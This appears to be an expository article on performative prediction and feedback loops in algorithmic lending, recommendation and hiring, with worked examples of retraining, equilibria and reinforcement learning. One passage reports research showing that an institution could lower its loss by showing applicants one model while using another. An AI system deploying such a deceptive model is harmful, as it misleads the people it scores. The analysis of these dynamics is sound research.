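# Short-Term Optimisation, Harmful Equilibria and Reinforcement Learning in Socio-Technical Systems

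## Systems that change the people they decide about

A socio-technical system consists of people, institutions and a deployed algorithm that adapt to one another. Examples include bank loan scoring, video recommendation and navigation services that route drivers around traffic jams. Operators usually tune these systems for results on the current population, such as fewer defaults this quarter or more clicks this week. This is short-term, or myopic, optimisation. It suits problems like weather forecasting, where the forecast does not change the weather. It is less obviously sensible where decisions change the population, because each round of tuning then starts with people whom the previous round helped to shape. Researchers in economics and machine learning have asked whether such tuning can lead a system into a bad long-run state and keep it there, and whether reinforcement learning, a family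 of methods for learning sequences of decisions, can find a way out that makes results worse at first.

### One lender and its borrowers

A bank that lends to a single pool of applicants might fit a model to past repayment records and lend to those whose predicted risk falls below a cut-off. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, describes two ways that deploying such a model changes the data. Applicants with a high predicted risk may pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also change their payment patterns because they know a model is scoring them, so the correlations in the old records stop holding. The bank then refits the model to the new data, the applicants respond to the new model, and the cycle repeats.

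People's response to a prediction can make it come true or prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts death, and doctors who see a high risk may withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. The other predicts readmission, and a high risk prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The bank's loop is self-fulfilling when a predicted default leads to a high interest rate, which then causes the default. The bank also records repayment only for the loans it grants, so the next refit has no data on whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

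Reinforcement learning researchers write such a loop as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which action and state together determine the reward and the odds of the next state. For the bank, the parts are these:

- The **state** s is whatever about the pool matters for future results, such as the share of applicants who would repay. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, use the whole joint distribution of people's features, outcomes and group membership.
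- The **action** a is the lending rule that the bank deploys this round.
- The **policy** π is the rule by which the bank chooses its action in each state.
- The **reward** r(s, a) is the bank's result for the round.
- The **transition** gives the odds of each possible next state, given the present state and action.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real populations may also respond to their history or to outside events, but leave these out to keep the problem tractable. Much of the work that Kehrenberg and colleagues survey drops the state altogether, so the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. This fits lending poorly, because a default stays on a borrower's record after the rule that led to the loan is no longer in use.

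With these parts in place, the two ways of running the bank come down to two objectives:

- **Short-term:** in state s, choose the action a that maximises r(s, a).
- **Long-term:** choose the policy π that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), summed over rounds t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls an agent with γ = 0 "completely myopic", and at that value the long-term objective is the same as the short-term one. γ can be read as the chance that the interaction continues for another round, which gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or ten rounds for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. How far ahead the agent looks in real time therefore also depends on how long a round lasts.

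### Where the loop comes to rest

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes each group by one number, its qualification rate. For a bank, this is the share of the group who would repay a loan. The people qualified in the next round are those who stayed qualified and those who became qualified. The probability of each depends on whether the person got the loan.

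Some invented numbers show what can follow. Suppose the bank cannot tell applicants apart, so it lends to everybody or to nobody. It gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. After a loan, 90 per cent of qualified people stay qualified and 40 per cent of unqualified people become so. After a refusal, the figures are 60 and 10 per cent. A myopic bank lends whenever more than half the pool would repay. If the pool starts above half, lending pulls the rate to 80 per cent, where it stays. If the pool starts below half, refusal pulls it to 20 per cent, and it stays there instead. On a line from 0 to 100 per cent, the movement looks like this:

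0 → → **20** ← ← ← 50 → → → **80** ← ← 100

Both marked points are equilibria, states of the system and population that persist because neither causes the other to change. (A refitted model is in the corresponding state, called performative stability, when it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces.) Individuals still change status. At the lower point, 8 per cent of the pool lose their qualification each round and another 8 per cent gain it. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the process ends there, and here the two basins meet at 50 per cent.

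Now let the bank at the lower point lend to everybody anyway.

| Round | Share who would repay | Bank's result per applicant | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 72.5% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 76.3% | 0.53 | 0.68 |

If it had kept refusing, it would have earned nothing in every round. The result t rounds after the start is 0.6 − 1.2 × (½)ᵗ, so the discounted total is 0.6/(1 − γ) − 1.2/(1 − γ/2), which is positive once γ exceeds two-thirds. That corresponds to a horizon of only three rounds, but rounds can be long. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses credit data in which the label "good risk" covers 18 months of behaviour, so three rounds would take four and a half years.

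Whether there are several equilibria depends on how people respond to acceptance. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a "leg-up" effect, where an accepted person gains resources or drive and is more likely to be qualified later, from a "lack of motivation" effect, where acceptance makes effort seem unnecessary. With a leg-up, a better pool leads a myopic bank to lend more, which improves the pool further, and this self-reinforcement makes two stable equilibria possible. When acceptance reduces motivation, the feedback counteracts any change, so a single pool has one equilibrium, though its qualification rate may never settle there. In simulations that started from criminal-recidivism data, the qualification rate oscillated in 29 per cent of the settings where a positive decision lowered it, and in none of those where a positive decision raised it.

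Zhang and colleagues mostly analyse systems with a unique equilibrium and leave those with several to later work. A myopic operator can do badly in either kind, but the remedies differ. In the invented example, two rounds of lending carry the pool past the boundary, after which a myopic bank would keep lending on its own. Where each rule has just one equilibrium, the bank can reach a better one by changing the rule. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a leg-up effect, a cut-off below the short-term optimum at every qualification rate raises the rate in equilibrium. But the bank has to keep that cut-off, because the pool would slide back under the myopic rule.

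### Better by which measure

An equilibrium is harmful if, by a stated measure, it is worse for the affected people than another equilibrium that could be reached. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) instead compares the equilibrium with the starting point. In its lending model, every fixed cut-off leads to a single equilibrium, which the paper calls positive if it is at or above both groups' starting averages, negative if it is at or below both, and mixed if it is between them. A positive equilibrium can still be harmful if a different rule would have led to a better one.

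The choice of measure matters more, and three measures should be kept separate: the operator's loss, the welfare of those affected, and equality between groups. In the invented example, the 80 per cent equilibrium is better for both the bank and the borrowers, and there are no groups to compare. In real lending, a policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses profit to measure the bank's outcome and the change in a group's mean credit score as a stand-in for its borrowers' welfare. A policy does "active harm" if the mean score falls, and "relative harm" if it improves less than it would have under pure profit-seeking.

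In one of Valdrighi and colleagues' simulations, the bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so lending is profitable only when the probability of repayment exceeds five-sixths. Repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and default removes 150, so a loan raises the expected score when that probability exceeds two-thirds. A profit-maximising bank therefore refuses applicants between the two thresholds, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

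A bank's accuracy can also improve because its borrowers have become less creditworthy. Valdrighi and colleagues show this in a deliberately extreme simulation, in which a default lowers a borrower's credit score by 150 points and nothing ever raises it. As the bank gave more weight to fairness between groups, it accepted more Black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay. Many defaulted and their scores fell, which made the bank more accurate because it could now correctly refuse them. The gain disappeared when the researchers evaluated the bank on the loans it granted, so looking only at accuracy would have been misleading.

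A narrower gap between groups can be similarly misleading. In another of their simulations, a rule designed to equalise refusal rates did so partly by raising the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 points. The gap narrowed, but the white applicants whom the new cut-off excluded were worse off.

### Learning from trials

If the bank knew all the transition odds, it could calculate the best policy. The calculation rests on Bellman's equation, in which V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy:

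V*(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V*(s′)] }

The value of a state is the highest achievable sum of this round's reward and the discounted value of the next state, s′. With γ = 0.9, the 50 per cent state in the example has a value of about 4.9. Lending at 20 per cent therefore has a value of −0.6 + 0.9 × 4.9, or about 3.8, compared with 0 for refusing for ever.

A bank rarely knows those odds. Reinforcement learning works from experience instead, from records of which state the system was in, what it did, what it earned and which state came next. One standard method, temporal-difference learning, corrects its estimate V after every step:

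V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is a small step size, and the bracket is the difference between the old estimate and what the round yielded. Over many repetitions, the high value of the 80 per cent state spreads back to the states that lead to it.

For that to happen, the learner must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that looks worse on its current estimates. A bank that always refuses at 20 per cent never explores. Exploration alone is not enough. Many advertising systems use bandit methods, which assume that an action affects the reward but not the next state. A bandit learner that tried lending once at 20 per cent would record a loss of 0.6 and count the trial as a failure, even though the trial had moved the pool to 50 per cent.

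The trials can take place in a simulator or on real applicants. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator who can simulate the population's response in enough detail can run as many rounds as it likes without affecting real applicants. The resulting policy is only as good as the simulated response, and usually nobody knows how the population would really respond. The alternative is online learning, which takes place during deployment, so every trial has real consequences. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that common methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, and at 18 months a round, ten rounds of lending take fifteen years. Online learning also raises an ethical problem, which Valdrighi and colleagues illustrate with a court that decides bail by coin flip to learn from the result.

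### The hypothesis

Yin and colleagues hypothesised in 2023 that a reinforcement learning agent may learn to accept worse results for a while and so "drive the system towards more desirable equilibria". In their problem, the agent must keep its cumulative loss low over a fixed number of rounds, subject to a limit on cumulative disparity between groups, without knowing at the start how the population will respond. Their algorithms did this in simulated populations, but the researchers acknowledge that true validation would need deployment on real ones, which "may be practically and ethically fraught".

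The hypothesis goes well beyond the original tests when it is extended to systems that rank, route or advise. It also combines four questions, and it fails in a given case if the answer to any of them is no.

1. **Does short-term optimisation settle?** If the population keeps overshooting, as in the oscillating simulations, there is no resting point to escape from.
2. **Is the resting point bad?** A myopic bank whose pool starts at 60 per cent in the invented example ends at 80 without any foresight. And "bad" has to name its measure, since an equilibrium can suit the operator and not the borrowers.
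3. **Does a sacrifice pay?** Zhang and colleagues note that giving up immediate utility need not mean giving up total utility, but the answer turns on the discount factor, the size of the early loss and how long it lasts. It also turns on who pays. In the first round of the table, four borrowers in five default, and those who recover later may not be the same people.
4. **Can a learner find it?** A profitable sacrifice may exist and still be out of reach, if the learner gets too few rounds, if the trials do too much damage, or if other systems are adapting to the same people at the same time.

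## Where repeated retraining settles

For operators who fit predictive models, a well-developed theory addresses the first two of those questions, whether short-term optimisation settles and whether it settles somewhere bad. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and basic definitions. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. The theory has strong results on when repeated refitting settles. Its results on whether refitting settles somewhere good are weaker, and some are discouraging.

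### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for the numbers that specify a model, such as the weights in a credit score. A data point z is usually a person's features together with the outcome, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts that point. The new ingredient is the **distribution map**, D(θ), which gives the data that the population produces once the operator deploys θ. The other definitions build on it:

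- The **performative risk** PR(θ) is the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ). It is the loss the operator incurs after people have responded.
- **Retraining**, or repeated risk minimisation, sets θₜ₊₁ to the model with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ), the data that the present model produced.
- A **performatively stable** model is, as before, the best fit to its own data, so retraining returns the same model.
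- A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest performative risk of all.

An operator tests whether a model is stable by holding the data fixed and checking whether another model would fit them better. Testing whether it is optimal means comparing each model on the data that model would produce. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that an operator can therefore certify a stable model by refitting once, but would need to know how people would respond to every alternative to certify an optimal one.

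### Why retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem uses three constants. (The symbol γ is conventional here and has nothing to do with the discount factor.)

- **Sensitivity, ε.** Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift points to turn one dataset into the other.
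- **Smoothness, β.** Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, by at most β.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that θ moves away from the minimum.

If two models are a distance d apart, their datasets differ by at most εd. The average loss on the second dataset has zero slope at the model that best fits that dataset, so the average loss on the first dataset has a slope of at most βεd there. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two datasets' best fits are at most βεd/γ apart. One round of retraining therefore turns a distance of d into at most (εβ/γ)d.

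If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the gap between any two starting models, and every starting model leads towards the same stable model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9 per cent of the initial gap.

The condition also rules out the kind of trap described earlier, in which a hypothetical bank's starting point decided whether its pool ended at 20 or 80 per cent. That bank's all-or-nothing cut-off turned a small change in the pool into a large change in lending. Where the theorem applies, there is only one resting point, though it may be a poor one.

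The guarantee fails at a ratio of 1. Perdomo and colleagues consider a squared loss with an outcome of 1 + εθ, for which β equals γ. Retraining then gives θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ, which settles at 1/(1 − ε) when ε is below 1 but grows by one unit every round when ε = 1. Without strong convexity, even very weak feedback can make retraining alternate for ever between two extremes.

Repeated retraining can also fail to settle when people respond abruptly to a forecast. Suppose a navigation service publishes a forecast θ between 0 and 1 of a jam on some road. If θ is at least ½, drivers avoid the road and no jam forms, so the outcome is 0. If θ is below ½, they all take it and a jam forms, so the outcome is 1. When the service starts with a forecast of 0, a jam forms and it refits to 1. The road then empties and it refits to 0. This cycle continues indefinitely because no stable model exists. The service's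 squared loss is 1 every round, the maximum possible, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of 0.25.

### A loan forecast worked through

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, retell it as a loan. Each applicant has one feature X, which is +1 in a stronger group and −1 in a weaker one. The parts are these:

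- probability of repayment: ½ + μX + εθX
- the bank's forecast: ½ + θX
- loss: the squared difference between forecast and outcome

Here μ is half the difference between the groups' repayment rates when the bank makes the same forecast for both. The parameter θ is how sharply the bank distinguishes the groups, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects repayment, for example through the interest rate. Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, the largest ε for which every θ from 0 to 1 gives a valid probability.

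A bank that starts at θ = 0 forecasts 50 per cent for everybody, and the groups repay at rates of 70 and 30 per cent. The best fit to those data is θ = 0.2. Once the bank deploys it, the rates move apart to 76 and 24 per cent, and the next best fit is 0.26. Each retraining follows θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.3θₜ, so the next value is 0.278. The sequence settles where θ = 0.2 + 0.3θ, at 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286.

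To find the optimum, note that a forecast f of an event with probability p has an expected squared loss of p(1 − p) + (p − f)². Substituting the bank's numbers gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.4θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.5.

| Model | θ | Forecast, stronger / weaker | Actual repayment, stronger / weaker | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction | 0 | 50% / 50% | 70% / 30% | 0.25 |
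| Stable | 0.286 | 78.6% / 21.4% | 78.6% / 21.4% | 0.168 |
| Optimal | 0.5 | 100% / 0% | 85% / 15% | 0.15 |

Retraining leaves the bank with a higher loss than the optimal model would. But the optimal model describes borrowers less accurately than the stable one, since it forecasts certain default for people who repay 15 per cent of the time. Its loss is lower because extreme forecasts push people towards extreme behaviour, which is easier to predict. The weaker group repays 21.4 per cent of the time under the stable model and 15 per cent under the optimal one. That group repays most under the model with the highest loss, which makes no distinction between borrowers.

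A lower long-run loss need not help the people concerned. Moving from the stable model to the optimal one does harm if the measure is repayment in the weaker group. The repayment rate rises by as much in the stronger group as it falls in the weaker one, so total repayment falls only if the weaker group is larger. *Performative Prediction* aims to minimise a loss, and *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that the choice of loss can encode very different aims, including accuracy and favourable outcomes. "Optimal" in this theory means only that a model minimises the chosen long-run loss, so a bank whose loss penalised every default, predicted or not, would have a different optimum.

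The bank could reduce its loss further by showing applicants one model and using another. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that doing this can bring an institution's loss below that of the performative optimum. In the example, the bank could publish θ = 1, which would lead everyone in the stronger group and nobody in the weaker group to repay. It could then forecast repayment perfectly by using θ = 0.5 itself.

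### What retraining minimises

The loan formula has two terms. The first, p(1 − p), is the loss that remains even with the best possible fit to the present data. The second, (p − f)², is the extra loss from falling short of that fit. Retraining reduces the second term to zero but treats the first as fixed. The optimal model has a second term of 0.0225, but this misfit lowers the first term from 0.168 to 0.1275.

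The same split works for any loss. Let L(θ′, θ) be the average loss of model θ′ on the data that θ produces, and define

gap(θ) = L(θ, θ) − min over θ′ of L(θ′, θ).

The gap is never negative, because θ is among the candidates in the minimum, and it is zero exactly when θ is stable. The fixed points of a myopic process therefore minimise an ordinary objective, the gap, but not the loss that the operator cares about. For the loan, the gap equals (0.2 − 0.7θ)². Game theorists use a very similar quantity called the duality gap.

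This describes where retraining can settle but doesn't establish that it will. In the traffic example, the gap never reaches zero. Its minimum is 0.25, at θ = ½, but retraining alternates between two forecasts where the gap is 1. An operator who tried to minimise the gap directly would also no longer be myopic, because one way to shrink it is to change how people behave.

### How far the stable model can be from the optimal one

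Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. This bound is small when people respond weakly and the loss is not very steep. In the loan example, where θ runs from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.214.

The bound can also be empty. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where the single stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. The data consist of one point, z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting the first into the second gives

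PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ².

The only stable model is θ = 0. If ε is greater than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and every other model does better. The size of the shortfall depends only on how large θ is allowed to be, so it has no upper limit.

With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the convergence condition holds and each round multiplies θ by 0.75. If an operator starts at θ = 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then to −0.08, and approaches 0. Each retrained model is the best fit to the latest data but has a higher loss than the one before. For any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β in this example, retraining converges reliably to the worst available model. The example is artificial, but it shows that convergence alone is not evidence that a model is good.

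Miller and colleagues also give conditions under which an operator can find the optimum. Suppose that blending two models, in any proportions, produces data no harder for any fixed model to predict than a mixture, in the same proportions, of the data those two produce. If ε is also at most γ/(2β), the performative risk has a single low point, and an operator can find it by trying nearby models and moving towards lower risk. In the loan example the threshold is 0.5, so ε = 0.3 is small enough. A faster method estimates how the data respond to the model, then calculates the best model from that estimate. Both methods require the operator to deploy models other than the current best fit, which plain retraining never does.

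### Populations that respond slowly

The distribution map leaves out delays and memory of earlier models. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the next population depend on both the current population and the deployed model. They assume that a unit change in either moves the next population by at most ε.

The distance between two such systems can be measured as the distance between their populations plus the distance between their models. After one round, the populations differ by at most ε times that sum, and the refitted models differ by at most β/γ times the new distance between the populations. Each round therefore multiplies the sum by at most ε(1 + β/γ). Retraining is certain to converge if this factor is below 1, which is a stricter requirement than before. Brown and colleagues give an example, using squared loss with β = γ, in which each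 change in the model is 2ε times the previous one. With ε = 0.6, the changes grow by 20% each round, even though εβ/γ is only 0.6.

Waiting for the population to settle before each refit can be worse than not waiting. A settled population has responded to the model many times over, and the distance between two settled populations can be as large as ε/(1 − ε) times the distance between their models. In the same example, this raises the factor per refit to 1.5. In general, the guarantee for an operator who waits needs the same condition as the guarantee for one who does not.

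Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss on the population that results from keeping it deployed. When ε is below 1, stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of each other, so the bound loosens as the population depends more on its past state.

When repayment responds slowly, switching to the better model raises the bank's loss at first, which does not happen in the instant version of the loan example. Suppose the bank is at its stable model, switches to θ = 0.5 and stays there, while repayment moves a quarter of the remaining way towards its new level each round. The bank's losses are then 0.198, 0.186, 0.177, 0.170 and 0.165, compared with 0.168 if it had not switched. It does worse for four rounds, and its total loss becomes lower than it would have been without the switch only in the tenth. A bank that retrains would never make the switch,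 because the better model has a loss of 0.214 on the data available at the start. If the bank were moved there anyway, retraining would bring it back. Staying at the better model benefits the bank in the long run but, as before, lowers repayment in the weaker group.

The convergence conditions are for the worst case, and simulations suggest they are stricter than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 credit records to simulate a population whose members adjust features such as their number of open credit lines to look less risky. Of the response strengths they tried, only ε = 0.01 met the condition. In Brown and colleagues' adaptation, three groups respond respectively to the current model, the previous one and the one before that, and retraining converged at ε = 1 and ε = 25. The fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten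 rounds, but the difference disappeared as the models settled.

Most of the evidence here comes from simulation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that its population responds by a fixed rule, let alone to measure ε. They take their theorems to mean that simple retraining is sensible if the world does not respond too strongly.

### When people respond strongly

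Above the threshold of εβ/γ = 1, a stable model may exist but be infeasible to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable model in this range is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. The problem becomes hard just above 1 when the operator wants high precision, and it is hard even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model. They also show that any method built on refitting can need an exponential number of refits, so a better retraining schedule would not remove the difficulty.

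Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by allowing a mixture of models instead of requiring a single one. A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, both measured on the data that arose. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the data. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the operator picks at random among the models such a learner has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have a much lower average loss on the data the mixture generates. The approximation error is the regret divided by T, so it shrinks towards zero as T grows.

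The proof uses the fact that no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees the model before choosing the data. A population that responds to the model is one such opponent. The remaining sampling noise averages to zero because each data point is a fresh draw from the population's current response. The proof assumes no limit on how strongly or abruptly people respond, which matters in practice because many decisions use a cut-off. For example, schools often help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level, so a tiny change in a prediction can change a student's prospects.

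Retraining becomes a no-regret method for strongly convex losses if the operator fits each model to the whole history instead of the latest batch. In the traffic example, the forecasts then run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, approaching ½, and the loss per round falls towards 0.25. For a lender, though, a mixture means the rule an applicant faces depends partly on a random draw.

Farina and Perdomo present their theorem as an explanation of why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback. It is much less informative about where those methods end up, because regret is measured by comparing models on the data that arose, not on the data another model would have brought about. The invented bank stuck at 20 per cent would lose money by lending to that same pool every round, so refusing everybody leaves it with no regret, even though lending would have improved the pool and eventually been profitable.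 Under Farina and Perdomo's extension of the theorem to populations with memory, this trap counts as stable. They acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and leave open which conditions would make them optimal.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, does make a claim about quality. The result assumes that the average outcome for an item x is a·f\*(x) + b·h(x), where h is the deployed prediction and f\* is a "stable signal" that the model does not influence. For a video platform, the outcome might be watch time, f\* the quality of the video, and b the extra viewing that comes from promoting videos with high predictions. The operator refits by least squares with a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives

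fₜ₊₁ = (a·f\* + b·fₜ)/(1 + δ).

If |b| is below 1 + δ, repeated retraining settles at a·f\*/(1 + δ − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 3, the model's own influence is thirty times that of quality, and retraining without a penalty diverges. With a penalty of δ = 6, retraining settles at 0.025·f\*. The predictions are then a fortieth of the signal but still rank the videos correctly. The first model's influence shrinks by more than half each round.

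This is a better guarantee than stability alone. With the same numbers and no penalty, the formula gives exactly one stable model, −0.05·f\*, which ranks the worst videos first and still fits the data it produces. Hardt also shows how to estimate b from three consecutive models and then compute the unpenalised stable model directly. When b exceeds 1, this shortcut gives the reversed ranking.

Retraining recovers a ranking, but many decisions depend on levels. In the loan example, the stable and optimal models both rank the stronger group first, yet the weaker group repays at different rates under each. A penalty can also compress forecasts until they are useless for the decision. With δ = 2, the loan model settles at θ = 0.074 and forecasts 57 per cent for the stronger group, so a bank that lends only above 60 per cent would refuse everybody. Anagnostides and colleagues make the general point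 that extra regularisation can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

The order is sure to be preserved only if feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose two videos have signals of 1.0 and 0.8, and promotion has no effect on the first but a feedback strength of 0.5 on the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1.0 and 1.6, and the worse video ranks first. In this case, a penalty above 1.5 restores the right order. Hardt's analysis also allows the signal to change over time, and if it settles, the predictions settle in proportion to it. Even a stable signal does not always measure merit. If years of refusals leave a group less able to repay, the signal falls, and a lender that retrains its model will track the fall accurately.

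## How selection rules lock in low qualification and inequality

The theory of retraining takes people's response to a model as given, whereas economists who study discrimination have derived it from incentives. Learning a trade, preparing for an entrance exam or paying down old debts takes time and money, and people do these things to qualify only if their chance of acceptance rises enough to make it worthwhile. Employers, colleges and lenders judge applicants partly by how many people like them currently qualify. If they expect few to qualify, they set a high standard, which makes qualifying worthwhile for fewer people and so confirms the expectation.

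### Two identical groups, two outcomes

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model this loop for job assignments. It has four steps:

1. Workers decide whether to invest in a skill. The cost differs from person to person, and G(c) is the share of the group whose cost is at most c.
2. The employer cannot observe the skill. It knows a worker's group and a noisy test result, and it believes that a share π of the group is qualified.
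3. The employer accepts every applicant whose expected contribution is positive. This gives qualified workers a chance a₁(π) of acceptance and unqualified workers a chance a₀(π).
4. Acceptance is worth ω to a worker, so a worker invests if the cost is at most ω[a₁(π) − a₀(π)].

In equilibrium the employer's belief is correct:

π = G(ω[a₁(π) − a₀(π)])

People's incentive to qualify depends on how much qualifying raises their chance of being accepted. An employer that accepts everybody therefore gives them no more reason to qualify than one that accepts nobody.

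Some invented numbers show how the equation can have several solutions. Let acceptance be worth 1, let costs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the employer gain 1 from a qualified worker and lose 1 on an unqualified one. The test works as follows:

| | Clear pass | Unclear | Clear fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Unqualified | 0% | 40% | 60% |

More than half of the workers with an unclear result are qualified whenever π is above one-third. If the employer believes that 60 per cent of group A are qualified, it accepts unclear results from A, so qualified workers always get a job and unqualified ones have a 40 per cent chance. The difference between these chances is 0.6, and 60 per cent of the group invest. If the employer believes that only 20 per cent of group B are qualified, it accepts only clear passes from B, so a qualified worker has a 20 per cent chance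 and an unqualified worker has none. The difference is 0.2, and 20 per cent invest.

The groups have the same costs, the same test and the same prize, yet the employer hires 76 per cent of A and 4 per cent of B. Its beliefs are accurate. It earns 0.44 per applicant from A and 0.04 from B, so the lower equilibrium is worse for both the employer and the applicants. A myopic employer keeps the strict rule because accepting unclear results from the current cohort of B would lose 0.12 per applicant, even though the next cohort would respond to the better odds.

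The equilibrium a group reaches depends on whether its qualification rate starts above or below one-third. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) uses the rate under a perfect test as its benchmark, where everyone whose cost is below the value of acceptance invests. That rate would be 100 per cent here, so the noise in the test lowers group A's rate too.

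Groups can also differ in how much they expect to gain from being accepted, for instance because one expects worse treatment in the job. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) models a contest in which candidates base their effort on this expected gain. Their choices widen the gap between groups when few candidates are selected, such as one in ten.

### Qualification by imitation

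Workers in Coate and Loury's model calculate the return on a skill. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, assume only that people copy members of their own group who are doing better. This leads to the replicator equation, which biologists use for the spread of a trait. If s is the group's qualification rate, and W₁ and W₀ are the average payoffs of its qualified and unqualified members, the next round's rate is

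s′ = s·W₁ / (s·W₁ + (1 − s)·W₀).

The equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people:

s′/(1 − s′) = [s/(1 − s)] × (W₁/W₀)

Each round therefore multiplies the group's odds by the ratio of the payoffs.

Suppose a lender uses a score x between 0 and 1, with density 2x among qualified people and 2(1 − x) among unqualified people. The lender gains 1 on a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one. If a share p of people is qualified, the lender's best cut-off for the current round is 1 − p. Qualified people then have a chance p(2 − p) of getting a loan, and unqualified people have a chance p². Suppose also that a loan is worth 1 to the borrower and that staying unqualified saves effort worth 0.32. The payoffs are then W₁ = p(2 − p) for qualified people and W₀ = p² + 0.32 for unqualified people, so qualifying is the better choice only while p is between 20 and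 80 per cent. Below 20 per cent, the cut-off is so high that even qualified people seldom get a loan, and above 80 per cent, it is so low that unqualified people usually get one too.

Two groups of equal size start at 70 and 30 per cent, and the lender applies one cut-off to both:

| Round | Cut-off | Group A qualified | Group B qualified | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
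| 2 | 0.44 | 75% | 36% | 39 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 83% | 47% | 36 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 85% | 51% | 34 |
| Long run | 0.20 | 92% | 68% | 24 |

Both groups improve, but the gap never closes. Because both face the same cut-off, they have the same payoff ratio, so A's odds stay 5.4 times B's. The process stops when the pool reaches 80 per cent, because qualified and unqualified people then do equally well and nobody has a reason to copy anyone. Raab and Liu prove more generally that, under a classifier that ignores group membership, a gap can last indefinitely between groups that differ only in their starting rates.

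Separate cut-offs, each based on the group's own rate, would take both groups in the example to 80 per cent. But they would expose a group that starts with a low rate to the trap. If B started at 15 per cent, its rate would fall to 12.5, 9 and 5 per cent in the next three rounds and continue towards zero. The common cut-off would have stayed low enough for B to improve because group A's rate was high.

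The persistence result depends on people copying only within their own group. If members of B also copied successful members of A, the two rates would move together and the gap would shrink. This is probably the model's weakest assumption, because groups are rarely so isolated in practice.

### Fairness rules over many rounds

An obvious remedy is to constrain the selector. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups, and equal opportunity requires this only among qualified people. Both rules are static because the institution checks them against the current population in each round. Their long-run effect depends on how people respond to acceptance, and the main studies assume different responses.

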